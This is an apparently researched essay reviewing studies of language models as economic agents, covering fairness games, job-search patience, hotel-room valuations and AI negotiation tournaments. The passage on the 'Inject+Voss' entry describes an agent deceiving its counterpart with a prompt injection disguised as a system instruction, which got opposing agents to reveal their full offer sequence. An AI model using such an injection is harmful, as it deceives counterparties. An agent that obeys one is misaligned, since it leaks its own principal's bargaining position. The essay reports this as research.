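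### Ten models divide a pot

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a variant of the dictator game. The recipient could refuse the offer, but the player making the offer then kept the whole pot, so the most profitable offer was zero.

The prompt came in three versions. In the first-person version, the model divided the pot with the user. In the third-person version, it played "Player A" against "Player B". In the adviser version, it helped Player A choose, and the prompt added that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible. The estimated offers, in percent of the pot, were:

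| Model | Adviser, goal stated | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |

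Cook and colleagues attribute the differences between columns to perspective, but the adviser prompt is also the only one that states a goal, which could explain much of the difference. Mistral Small 3.2 offered half the pot when the prompt didn't state an aim and almost nothing when a sentence stating one was added. If the stated goal is the cause, a principal could easily remedy the problem by adding such a sentence.

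Asking for the most points didn't work for every model. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still gave away half the pot. The prompt stated the goal, so a missing instruction can't explain that loss, which looks more like a lack of skill. One of Phi 4's explanations also suggests this. It justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game the first player would have kept everything if the other player had refused. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it expected the other player to accept something rather than get nothing, but it happened to reach the profitable answer.

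The size of the pot hardly affected the offers. Giving the models a character to play also had little effect, except on Gemma 3. Across 60 fictional characters, the choice of character explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and at most 6% of the variation in the other models' offers.

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers, with a Gumbel random term like the one in the portfolio experiments. The guilt weight was between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3's answers never varied, so the method gave no estimate for it. The envy weights ranged from 1.1 to 3.3. The human benchmarks, taken from a meta-analysis, are about 0.42 for guilt and 0.49 for envy. Cook and colleagues conclude that most models are more averse to inequality than people are.

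There is some reason to doubt the size of these weights. An even split shows only that the guilt weight is above one half. The estimate of how far above depends on how tightly a model's answers cluster around the even split and on the assumed form of the random term. Taken literally, a guilt weight above 1 means that a player who is ahead would destroy a dollar of her own just to narrow the gap by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such weights as implausible, and the models had no chance to destroy money in this experiment. It is safer to conclude that most of these models split evenly more reliably than people do.

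### The same game in disguise

If a model's choices reflect an aversion to unequal payoffs, they should do so in any scenario. Cook and colleagues tested this by rewriting the game as scenarios that don't look like a game. In one, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game, and the trader earns the most by offering no discount.

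Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in this version. In another version, a landlord could cut the rent of a tenant who was paying the market rate. OLMo 2 suggested cutting the rent by about 22% and Phi 4 by 16%, far below the shares they gave away in the plain game. Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the plain game, suggested 13%.

In a third story, someone sells leftover yen to an acquaintance. Phi 4 recommended a discount of 53%, which few people would give. Changing the buyer to a best friend made no measurable difference to the recommendations of any of the five models for which the paper reports results. Most people would probably treat a best friend better than an acquaintance, so an agent that treats the two alike by default would be wrong for many people.

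The paper also shifted offers by changing the models' internal activity directly, a method that belongs with the ways of changing defaults.

### Offers the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a generous offer can earn the proposer more because the other player may reject a low one, so an agent needs both a preference and a guess about what the other player will accept. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the game with amounts from $10 to $10,000. The models proposed splits and, in separate prompts, named the smallest share they would accept. The researchers also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times.

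The paper also estimates how much of the best feasible payoff each model's proposals gave up. It assumes that human opponents accept any offer of at least 25%, which is close to what the human envy weight of 0.49 implies. For AI opponents, it uses the average minimum that the same model named as a responder. The last two columns below show the estimates for models advising a person, the case closest to delegation. The paper gives both figures for five of the six models. All numbers in the table are percentages.

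| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share | Payoff given up against an AI | Payoff given up against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 0.2 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23 | 12 | 86 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 33 | 16 | 100 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44 | 10 | 50 | 83 |
| Mistral (7B) | 62 | 47 | 45 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68 | 36 | – | – |

Offers varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. When Llama 3.3 (70B) played for itself against another AI, it offered more than 90% of the money. When it advised a person, its offers were about 72 percentage points lower. As the stakes rose, four of the models became less generous, Gemma 3 became more generous, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same percentage split whatever the stakes.

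Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human ratings makes some models too polite to bargain well. This could explain the offers above 50%, but when models advised people bargaining with other people, the larger losses came from offers that were too low. The paper's regressions imply that for a $10 split between two people, Gemma 3, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 (70B) advised offering almost nothing. If people refuse anything below 25%, someone who follows that advice earns nothing. DeepSeek advised an even split, which leaves the proposer $5, compared with $7.50 from offering 25%. Mistral advised giving away about 70% and Llama 3.2 (3B) about 85%.

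These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cutoff. GPT-5 mini's low offers would be nearly ideal if people accepted them. Against AI opponents, its offers averaged under 2%, and the minimum it would accept averaged under 1%. It could have lost 96% only if most of its offers fell just short of that minimum, in which case slightly higher offers would have turned nearly all of the loss into a gain.

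People may also judge an agent's offers more harshly than a person's. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about both games, offering a bonus for correctly guessing the most common answer. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model acting for someone than the same offer from a person. A principal whose model makes stingy offers by default could therefore lose more deals than the usual cutoff for rejecting a person's offer suggests.

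An offer above 50% isn't a sign of strong inequality aversion either. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, nobody who puts positive weights on inequality gives away more than half, because that would leave her with less than the other person. The models mostly explain their offers as driven by a fear of rejection. Mistral, advising a person with $10 to split with an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. An even split was already very likely to be accepted, so the extra $4 barely improved the odds. If the explanation is accurate, the model either misjudged the risk of rejection or was extremely averse to it, and the offer alone doesn't show which. Bargaining over several rounds gives an agent more information about the other side, but also more chances to concede.

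### Waiting for a better offer

A seller who holds out for a better price needs patience as well as a tolerance for risk. Cook and colleagues measured patience with a job search based on economist John McCall's 1970 model. An unemployed worker receives a benefit of b dollars a day and one job offer a day, at a wage drawn from a known distribution. If she accepts, she earns that wage every day from then on. She also has a small chance of dying each day.

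The best strategy is to accept any wage above a fixed level, called the reservation wage. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow, reduced for the chance of dying. The reservation wage w* then solves

w* − b = [δ/(1 − δ)] × E[max(w − w*, 0)].

The left side is what the worker gives up by turning down w* and living on the benefit for another day. The right side is what she can expect to gain from a better offer tomorrow, counted over all the days she would earn it.

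Suppose the benefit is $100 and wage offers average $120 with a standard deviation of $20. A worker with a δ of 0.5 accepts anything above about $112, or roughly two offers in three. With a δ of 0.99, she accepts only offers above about $151, or about one in seventeen. An observer who knows the lowest wage a worker will accept can solve the equation for δ.

Eight of the ten models took this test, and their average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, a dollar that arrives in a month is worth about a tenth of a cent today, a much steeper discount than people apply when planning a career.

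The low discount factors probably show that the models underestimated the value of waiting. They should not be read as a preference for quick money, because the prompt told the models to maximize lifetime income, which gave them no reason apart from the chance of dying to value tomorrow's dollar less than today's. When the chance of dying rose, a good searcher would have accepted a lower wage, but none of the eight models measurably lowered its reservation wage.

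Nearly all the models also made the plainer mistake of sometimes accepting a wage below the unemployment benefit. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer. Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear cutoff, but a discount factor could explain only 874 of its 1,080 cutoffs, and only 324 of 758 for Phi 4 Reasoning. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 were less consistent than the ordinary one, so training for mathematical reasoning did not help here.

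The story again affected the models' choices. In one version, the worker became the owner of an asset that pays a dividend, and the wage offers became bids for it. Mistral Small 3.1 was much more patient about jobs than about the asset, with a discount factor of about 0.64 for jobs and 0.18 for the asset. Phi 4 was less patient about jobs, at about 0.20 compared with 0.58 for the asset. Even within one story, a model's estimated discount factor typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 from one set of wages and benefits to another.

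The problem seems to persist on questions that require less calculation than a job search. *Sparks of Rationality* gave models choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Most of them, including several with their thinking mode on, did not follow the expected pattern of being more likely to wait when the reward for waiting is bigger and less likely when the delay is longer.

### What a hotel room is worth

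The experiments so far involved trade-offs between amounts of money, but an agent that shops also has to decide how much a view or a free breakfast is worth. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. Each room had a price between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night (about $210 to $420) and six other features. The prompt told the model that the user relied on it to make all decisions.

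The researchers fitted a logit model to the choices, as economists do for commuters. Dividing its weight on a feature by its weight on the price gives the language model's willingness to pay, the extra price at which it is indifferent between having the feature and going without. The results, in Hong Kong dollars, stand here beside those of an earlier study of human travellers:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
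|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the average human did, and club access and free cancellation more. GPT-4o and Llama would book a room with club access even if it cost HK$1,000 more than an otherwise identical one. A traveller with average human tastes would lose HK$563 on that booking, because club access is worth only HK$437 to her.

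The human figures date from 2015 and come from a study for a single hotel, so they aren't a standard of correctness. Reusens and colleagues use them only for a sense of scale. The differences among the models are harder to dismiss, because two travellers with the same tastes could end up in different rooms if they used different agents.

The models valued the club highly partly because its description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without those words, their willingness to pay for it fell by about half. Adding boats and sunsets to the description of the view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A hotel could exploit this by describing its most profitable extras at length. The order of the two rooms also affected the values. GPT-4o valued the view at HK$116 in one order and HK$365 in the other.

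The researchers dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 (8B) and a version of Claude Haiku, because their choices made too little sense. The problems included picking the first room regardless of its features and apparently preferring higher prices.

### What information about the user changes

Because a real travel agent would know something about the traveller, Reusens and colleagues gave the models the user's past choices, a short description of the user, or both. This generally moved the models in the right direction, but often much too far.

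When the description was of a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. Even a student on a tight budget might pay a few dollars more for a room she can cancel.

The other description was of a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, almost thirty times the price of the most expensive room. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, so it becomes enormous when price hardly affects the choice. The figure means that Gemini nearly ignored the price, not that it would have paid that much. The description partly justified this, but few employers who cover a trip mean that the price doesn't matter at all.

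Past choices were also an imprecise guide to the user's preferences. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose about sixfold for Llama, more than eightfold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Gemini. Three choices aren't enough to tell whether the user likes clubs, likes views or just had a generous budget that week. When the researchers combined these examples with the business description, Gemini began to prefer higher prices for their own sake.

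More information did help in one case. With the student description alone, Llama produced several negative values, as if the student would pay to avoid the club. Adding three examples of cheap choices brought all values back to plausible levels. The same combination left GPT-4o with two negative values.

### Preference, norm or recognition

These habits could have at least three sources. A model might have something like a preference about payoffs, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula assumes. It might have learned social norms, meaning what people consider appropriate in a given situation. Or it might recognize a famous experiment and give the answer it associates with that experiment. The difference matters to a principal because only a preference about payoffs would carry over unchanged from a laboratory game to the sale of a car.

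The disguised games count against a pure preference about payoffs. The currency trade has the same payoffs as the plain game, so inequality aversion alone would produce the same offers. Learned norms fit better. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a standard formula in which a person who falls short of the norm loses utility in proportion to the square of the shortfall. If the norm is to give half of $100, a dictator who gives s gets

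u = (100 − s) − γ(50 − s)²,

where γ measures how much she cares about the norm. Her best gift is 50 − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. With a γ of 0.05 she gives $40, and with 0.1 she gives $45. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can produce such in-between gifts only with the help of the random term. The norm can also change with the story, since nobody expects a currency trader to give away half the position, whereas a modest rent cut for a tenant is fairly normal.

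Whether models recognize the famous game could also explain these results, because a disguise hides the game as well as changing the norm. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature in the models' reasoning and think the disguises worked partly by steering the models away from it. Many models immediately identified the job search task as McCall's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (a 2025 paper on patience in models) quotes a model that, when asked about its answer, said it had recognized a classic experiment and picked a switching point typical of people. But Araujo and Uhlig judge from their models' explanations that copying from the literature played little or no role. All of this evidence relies on what models write about themselves, which may not reflect what drove their choices.

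Experiments that change single words or look inside the model avoid that problem. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Larger models cooperated when the options had their usual names, "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral labels, the internal signal behind this cooperation had no effect. The signal was already present before the models were trained as assistants, so that training didn't create it.

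Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 (8B) when a prompt called it generous and when a prompt called it selfish, and isolated the difference. Adding that difference to the model's activity in other games changed its choices there too. In the trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope of getting some back, adding the difference raised the share the model invested from 16% to 43%, and subtracting it cut the share to 3%. The model's answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. A memorized answer to one famous game probably wouldn't affect choices in other games. But all the games were well known, so the result doesn't rule out that the model associates economics experiments in general with fairness.

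Whatever the source of these habits, a principal needs to know whether they carry over from one kind of decision to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with Gemma 4 (31B), Qwen 3.8 (27B) and Muse Glimmer (30B). The models answered 15 sets of one-off questions about sharing money and protecting the environment. They also played three games of up to five rounds in which their own earnings could conflict with the other player's earnings or with the environment. The prompts included the rule that the other player would follow.

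In the one-off questions, with no instruction about what to value, all three models gave the other player's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. The statistical analysis allowed for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier moves and random slips, so that these wouldn't be counted as selfishness. In final rounds, where there was no future to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the questions predicted.

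Estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour wasn't arbitrary. The results from Abels and colleagues therefore give a principal some reason to test an agent on a task with the same conflicts as the real one. An agent that splits $100 evenly in a questionnaire may still bargain hard over a car, so she can't rely on the questionnaire alone to predict how it will bargain.

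## How people's written instructions carry over into negotiations

The owner of the used car can also tell her agent how to bargain. She might ask it to open high, stay friendly, concede slowly and keep quiet about the loan. Another owner who wants the same thing would write different instructions, and the two agents might well get different prices. *Agentic Interactions*, which Imas, Lee and Misra released in December 2025, measures how much the result depends on who wrote the instructions.

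### One car and one goal

In the experiment, AI agents negotiated the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry LE in the Chicago area with 45,000 miles and no accidents. A seller who makes no deal can trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer who makes no deal can pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between splits a $4,000 surplus between them. Each participant wrote two instructions, one for an agent selling the car and one for an agent buying it, and these agents then haggled with those of other participants.

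According to the slides for *Agentic Interactions*, participants had to write a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the figures changed. The researchers showed them good and bad examples. Notes on Imas's January 2026 talk about the paper describe the bad examples as strict limits, such as a minimum price, and the good ones as a fuller account of goals and strategy. A minimum of $19,400 that makes sense for one Camry is useless for a car worth half as much. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting.

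The researchers paid each author a bonus of $1 per $1,000 of surplus, averaged over the buyer's and seller's roles. An author whose agents took everything in both roles would earn $4, and one whose agents always split evenly would earn $2. The two surpluses in every deal added up to $4,000, so the average author could not earn more than $2, however good the instructions were. Apart from avoiding breakdowns, which left both sides with nothing, an author could earn more only if another author earned less.

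A second group negotiated for themselves, each as either buyer or seller, with the same car, the same outside options and a bonus that also grew with the surplus. According to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, 299 people used agents, 304 negotiated for themselves, and each negotiation was limited to 12 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, and the researchers inserted every playbook into the same template.

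The researchers gave everyone the same goal by paying for surplus, so differences between the people who wrote instructions can't come from how much they need the money or like the car. A real owner who sells for $19,000 when another gets $21,000 may have wanted the money sooner, but in the experiment the lower price was a worse result for the seller.

Participants could still differ in how much they cared about fairness to the other side. On the podcast Empiricrafting, Imas recalled that some participants told their agents to propose an even split towards the end, and the agents did. These participants may have been acting out of kindness or looking for an easy way to secure a deal. Attitudes to risk probably mattered less, since so little money was at stake.

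### Fewer even splits

If everyone has the same goal and uses the same model, we would naturally expect similar prices. Imas explained on the podcast that an ordinary algorithm would use the budget and the outside option to maximize the surplus, and ignore everything else in the instruction. As people switched to agents, the variety that comes from their different ways of haggling would disappear.

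Delegating negotiations to AI agents did not narrow the spread of outcomes. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher between agents than between people. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average was only about 8% larger. The slides more cautiously describe the spread between people as similar to that between agents, or perhaps smaller, so it is less certain that delegation widened the spread.

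The shape of the distribution changed more. About 35% of deals between people split the surplus exactly in half, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. Some agents sold for close to $18,000, leaving the seller with almost none of the surplus. Imas argues that people follow norms such as splitting the difference, which keep outcomes close together, and that agents don't follow these norms unless told to.

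By a rough calculation, the drop in even splits is more than enough to account for the greater spread of the agents' deals. The calculation assumes that both distributions centre on an even split, so deals at exactly half add nothing to the variance. The other deals made up 65% of the total for people and 86% for agents. If those deals were equally spread out in both groups, the variance with agents would be 0.86/0.65, or about 1.32, times as high as with people. The actual ratio was about 1.17, so the agents' remaining deals may have been slightly closer together than the people's.

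Stated goals may also have reduced the number of even splits. Some of the models that Cook and colleagues tested stopped splitting evenly once the prompt stated a goal, and the people who wrote the Camry playbooks had a strong reason to state one.

### How much depends on the author

Because the same agent met many opponents, the researchers could separate an author's influence from the luck of the draw. Let sᵢⱼ be the seller's share of the surplus when author i's selling agent meets author j's buying agent. Then

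sᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the average share, aᵢ is the effect of i's instruction for the seller, bⱼ is the effect of j's instruction for the buyer, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The notes on Imas's talk report that the identities of the two authors, a and b, account for about 73% of the variation in outcomes.

The remaining 27% includes the model's randomness, since the same two playbooks don't always produce the same price, and clashes between particular playbooks. For example, two agents told never to concede first may do badly against each other even if each does well against everyone else.

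The agents knew nothing about their authors beyond what the authors had written, so the effect of an author is the same as the effect of her text. In this formula, facts about authors or texts could explain at most 73%. The author traits that the researchers measured explain about 17%. These were demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and delay, behaviour in economic games, negotiating experience and a tendency to think before answering. According to the notes, the strongest predictors were demographics, behaviour in games and negotiating experience.

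The text of the playbooks explains about 63% of the variation in price. To get this figure, the researchers turned each playbook into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The figure could be too high, because long lists of numbers can fit the results of a few hundred authors partly by chance. It also can't be added to the 17% that traits explain, because traits affect the price only through what people write, so the two figures partly overlap.

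The 17% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the outcome that the traits predict and the actual one. That is high for a link between someone's personality and background and the price their AI agent gets for a car. But it is of little use for predicting how any one person's agent will do, since more than three quarters of the variation between authors is unrelated to the measured traits.

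Most surprisingly, eLLMo reports that women's selling agents did better than men's in negotiations between agents, although women did worse than men as sellers in negotiations between people. A human buyer might respond to a woman's manner or to the fact that she is a woman, but a model given only the playbook can't respond to either unless the text reveals it. The advantage must therefore come from what the women wrote. The result comes from one role in the sale of one car, so it doesn't show that women are generally better at instructing agents.

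The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* also reports that the personality traits of the people who wrote the instructions shaped how their agents behaved, and that the effects of gender and personality were sometimes the opposite of those seen in interactions between people. This matters for whether agents can make markets fairer by hiding who the parties are, because hiding a seller's identity removes discrimination by the buyer but not differences in how sellers write.

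### Machine fluency

Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to serve one's own aims. According to the slides, it may become a new source of inequality. In the tournament, two people with the same car, goal and model can end up with different amounts of money because one of them writes better playbooks. Because the surplus was fixed, teaching everyone to write better playbooks would hardly have raised the average bonus, but a seller who improves while others don't takes money from the buyers she meets.

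eLLMo equates machine fluency with the 83% of the variation that the measured traits leave unexplained, but this can't be right. That 83% includes the randomness of the model, which isn't anyone's skill. And the researchers report that people's types partly predict their fluency, so it can't consist only of what the traits fail to explain.

It is harder to distinguish machine fluency from bargaining skill. A playbook may get a poor price because its author worded a good plan so badly that the agent did something else, or because the agent faithfully carried out a bad plan. For example, an author who believes that a seller should name her lowest acceptable price at the start, and says so clearly, will lose money because of her plan, not her wording. Both failures reduce the surplus, but only the first is a lack of fluency under the definition.

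The reversed gender gap suggests that writing a good playbook is at least partly a different skill from haggling. But one group wrote playbooks and a separate group negotiated for themselves, so the comparison is only between group averages. Measuring how far the two skills overlap in one person would require the same participants to do both tasks.

According to eLLMo, participants also instructed their buying agents more effectively than their selling agents. This may be because most people have more practice at buying than selling. The model may also have been better at buying than selling, regardless of its instructions.

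### Specification hazard

Even people who write instructions well leave gaps in them. Specification hazard is the danger that the model's unknown objectives will determine how those gaps are filled. Imas, Lee and Misra expect outcomes to depend less on how principals structure incentives and more on how well the model's objective matches the principal's.

eLLMo gives the example of a selling agent with the instruction to get the best deal possible. The agent might treat this as a reason to avoid conflict, to match the buyer's tone or to close in as few rounds as it can. Any of these would probably cost a patient seller money. She would see an agreed price and a polite conversation, with no sign that a different reading would have earned her more.

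A principal can reduce the hazard by letting the agent bargain against a simulated buyer, seeing where it concedes, and rewriting the instruction. The participants in the experiment could do this as many times as they liked, and their results still varied a great deal. Perhaps many of them stopped early because the bonus was small. A real owner would have more at stake but could rehearse only against simulated buyers, who may behave quite differently from the real one.

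A user could also keep more of the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an advisor, a coach, and a delegate that acts for the user, all based on the same model, in a three-player bargaining game. Participants preferred the advisor, which left them more control, but groups earned the highest average surplus when a delegate was available.

### What the spread reveals about the model

Every agent in the Camry market ran on the same model, so the model's default preferences can't by themselves explain why one author did better than another. In the formula above, these defaults mostly affect m, the average share. The 73% therefore measures how much authors differ, and it would be the same if the defaults cost every seller another $300.

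The model could have such habits even if the average share were exactly one half. If it tends to concede early, for example, it lowers the price when acting for the seller and raises it when acting for the buyer, so the two effects cancel. The habit would show only when the agent faced a person or a different model. To measure it, a researcher could give one agent only the goal and the outside option and have it negotiate with all the others.

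Defaults can still affect the spread indirectly. Two people may both leave out of their instructions what to do when the other side threatens to walk away, and the model may fill that gap differently depending on the tone of the other instructions. Imas attributes much of the variation to effects like this, drawing on Misra's theory of foundation priors, in which the wording around the useful facts brings out different personas in a model. An instruction that begins with a joke may produce a more relaxed bargainer, even if the joke contains no information about the car.

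It is hard to say whether such an effect comes from the author or the model. Under the earlier division of the loss, it is a cost of wording when a sentence leads the agent to do something its author didn't mean, and a cost of silence when the model fills a real gap. The experiment measures the two together. It is strong evidence that people with the same aim write instructions that lead to very different results, but much weaker evidence about what the model would have done on its own.

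For the same reason, the results don't dispel the worry that a million agents on one model will err in the same direction. Over a large market, the differences between authors average out, leaving m. Prices could vary as much as they do today and still be too low for nearly every seller.

The researchers also tried better models, which made little difference. This is less surprising if both sides got them, because they still had only $4,000 to divide. A principal would also want to know what happens when only one side has the stronger model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded employees' belongings, the model seems to have mattered more than the bargaining style people asked for, judging by TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*.

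One of the podcast's hosts, who also co-wrote the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, doubted that the Camry results would carry over to real markets. He expects people's personal agents to hand negotiations to specialist agents that are built to bargain well and unlikely to be affected by how a request is phrased. Imas agreed that this could happen and called the study an existence proof. According to the notes on Imas's talk, the variation should shrink as developers train agents for negotiation and grow where principals want very different things.

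A specialist agent would help most with strategy, where nearly all sellers want the same advice. It would help less with the owner's attitude to risk or her wish to be fair to her neighbour's son, which it would still have to learn from her. In the Camry market, nobody had to explain such preferences because the researchers had fixed the goal. So badly stated aims could do more harm in real sales than the experiment suggests.

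### A tournament of prompts

Most negotiations cover more than price. A landlord and a tenant may care to different degrees about the rent, lease length and move-in date, so both can gain if each gives way on what matters less to them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition that included such cases. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and were recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. Their 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

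Participants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. The researchers then tested the participants' agents on an unseen case, the sale of a used table, and gave feedback. In the final round, the agents negotiated a chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each agent met every other agent twice. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that OpenAI provided access to the models.

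The judges considered each agent's own gain, the two sides' joint gain, the impression the agent left on the other side and how quickly it finished. The competition is therefore a less clean test of wording than the Camry experiment, because the prompts differed in what people were trying to achieve as well as in how well they expressed it. Someone who cared most about the joint gain would sensibly write a different prompt from someone who wanted the best price for the chair.

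Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. A warm prompt asks the agent to be friendly and sympathetic and to take the other side's needs seriously. A dominant one asks it to be firm and to press its own interests. A prompt can do both. For each outcome Y, the researchers estimated

Y = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε,

so that β₁ compares prompts that differ in warmth but are equally dominant. They ran this on all negotiations and again on only those that ended in a deal, with quite different results:

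| Trait of the prompt and outcome | All negotiations | Deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth: own points, several issues | higher | lower |
| Warmth: joint gain, several issues | higher | no clear effect |
| Dominance: own points, several issues | no clear effect | higher |
| Dominance: own gain, price only | higher | higher |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly worse terms in the rental and employment deals they made. Suppose, for example, that a cold agent closes 60% of its negotiations and earns 60 points per deal, while a warm one closes 90% and earns 50. The cold agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the warm one 45.

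The figures that cover only completed deals may make warmth look worse than it is. A warm agent closes some deals that a cold agent would have lost, and these are likely to be difficult ones with little to gain. They lower the warm agent's average without leaving it worse off.

In the negotiation transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language. All three were associated with reaching a deal, which may explain how warm agents kept the talks going. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. The researchers found no sign that warmth and dominance reinforced or weakened each other.

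MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), released when the study appeared in *PNAS*, describes two of the entries. The prompt "The Art of the Deal" instructed its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much for itself. The prompt "Therapist 2.0" described its agent as a therapist rather than a negotiator and instructed it to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. That agent did well on nearly everything the judges measured.

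An agent that walks away from a rude opponent may also be failing its own principal. If the last offer beat her outside option, she has lost money because her agent wouldn't tolerate the opponent's rudeness. Some people would approve and others would be furious. The instruction seldom covers this, so the model usually decides. But the opponent's offers may simply have been too poor to accept, in which case nobody lost anything when the agent walked away.

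The overall winner, "NegoMate", followed a prompt that made it prepare before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its role, its aims, how much each issue mattered and its walk-away point. Preparing this way is standard advice that people often don't follow. The prompt resembles the fuller playbooks that the Camry researchers gave as good examples, although one winner isn't enough to show that preparation caused its success.

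Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means hiding text in a conversation so that a model obeys it. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asked the other agent to list its offers from the opening one to its final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answer. Many opponents apparently complied. An agent that reveals its lowest price to a stranger lacks skill, whatever its principal's preferences, and few people would think to warn their agent about this. The person who wrote "Inject+Voss" had to decide that deceiving the other side was acceptable. A car owner who writes "get a good price" leaves that decision to the model too.

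The agents themselves rated the impression their opponents left. In a separate check, such ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider strong enough to suggest that the findings extend to negotiations with people. But at that correlation, the agents' ratings account for only about a third of the variation in people's ratings, so a principal whose agent deals with people should be careful about relying on ratings by agents.

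### Setting warmth on purpose

The competition can't establish that warmth itself caused the better results, because nobody assigned it at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have been more experienced negotiators, or may have written longer and more careful instructions. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose to settle this by experiment. A researcher would set an agent's warmth at, say, 50 out of 100 and its dominance at 80, then vary each number separately while keeping everything else the same.

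People find it hard to keep to an assigned negotiating style. They interpret an instruction to be "somewhat warm" in different ways, they lose patience with a hostile opponent, and few can remain both very warm and very firm. An agent can keep the same style for thousands of negotiations. Earlier studies of people had mixed results. One found that a warm style earned less in negotiations over price alone, while another found that strategic displays of positive emotion helped to close deals and win concessions. Vaccaro and Curhan suspect that each study tested only a few of the possible combinations of warmth and firmness.

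The best combination probably depends on the principal's situation. In one cited experiment with people, anger won concessions only from opponents with poor alternatives. Curhan makes a similar point to Walsh about the competition, saying he expects warmth to matter less when one side has nowhere else to go, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other behaves. An owner with a standing offer of $18,000 does have an alternative. The better that alternative is, the less she loses if talks break down, and the firmer she can be.

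The best manner may also change during a negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest that warmth could help more early on, while the two sides are still learning about each other, and dominance near the end, when they have to commit to terms. An agent could switch at the right moment more reliably than a person. Vaccaro and Curhan report no results on this yet.

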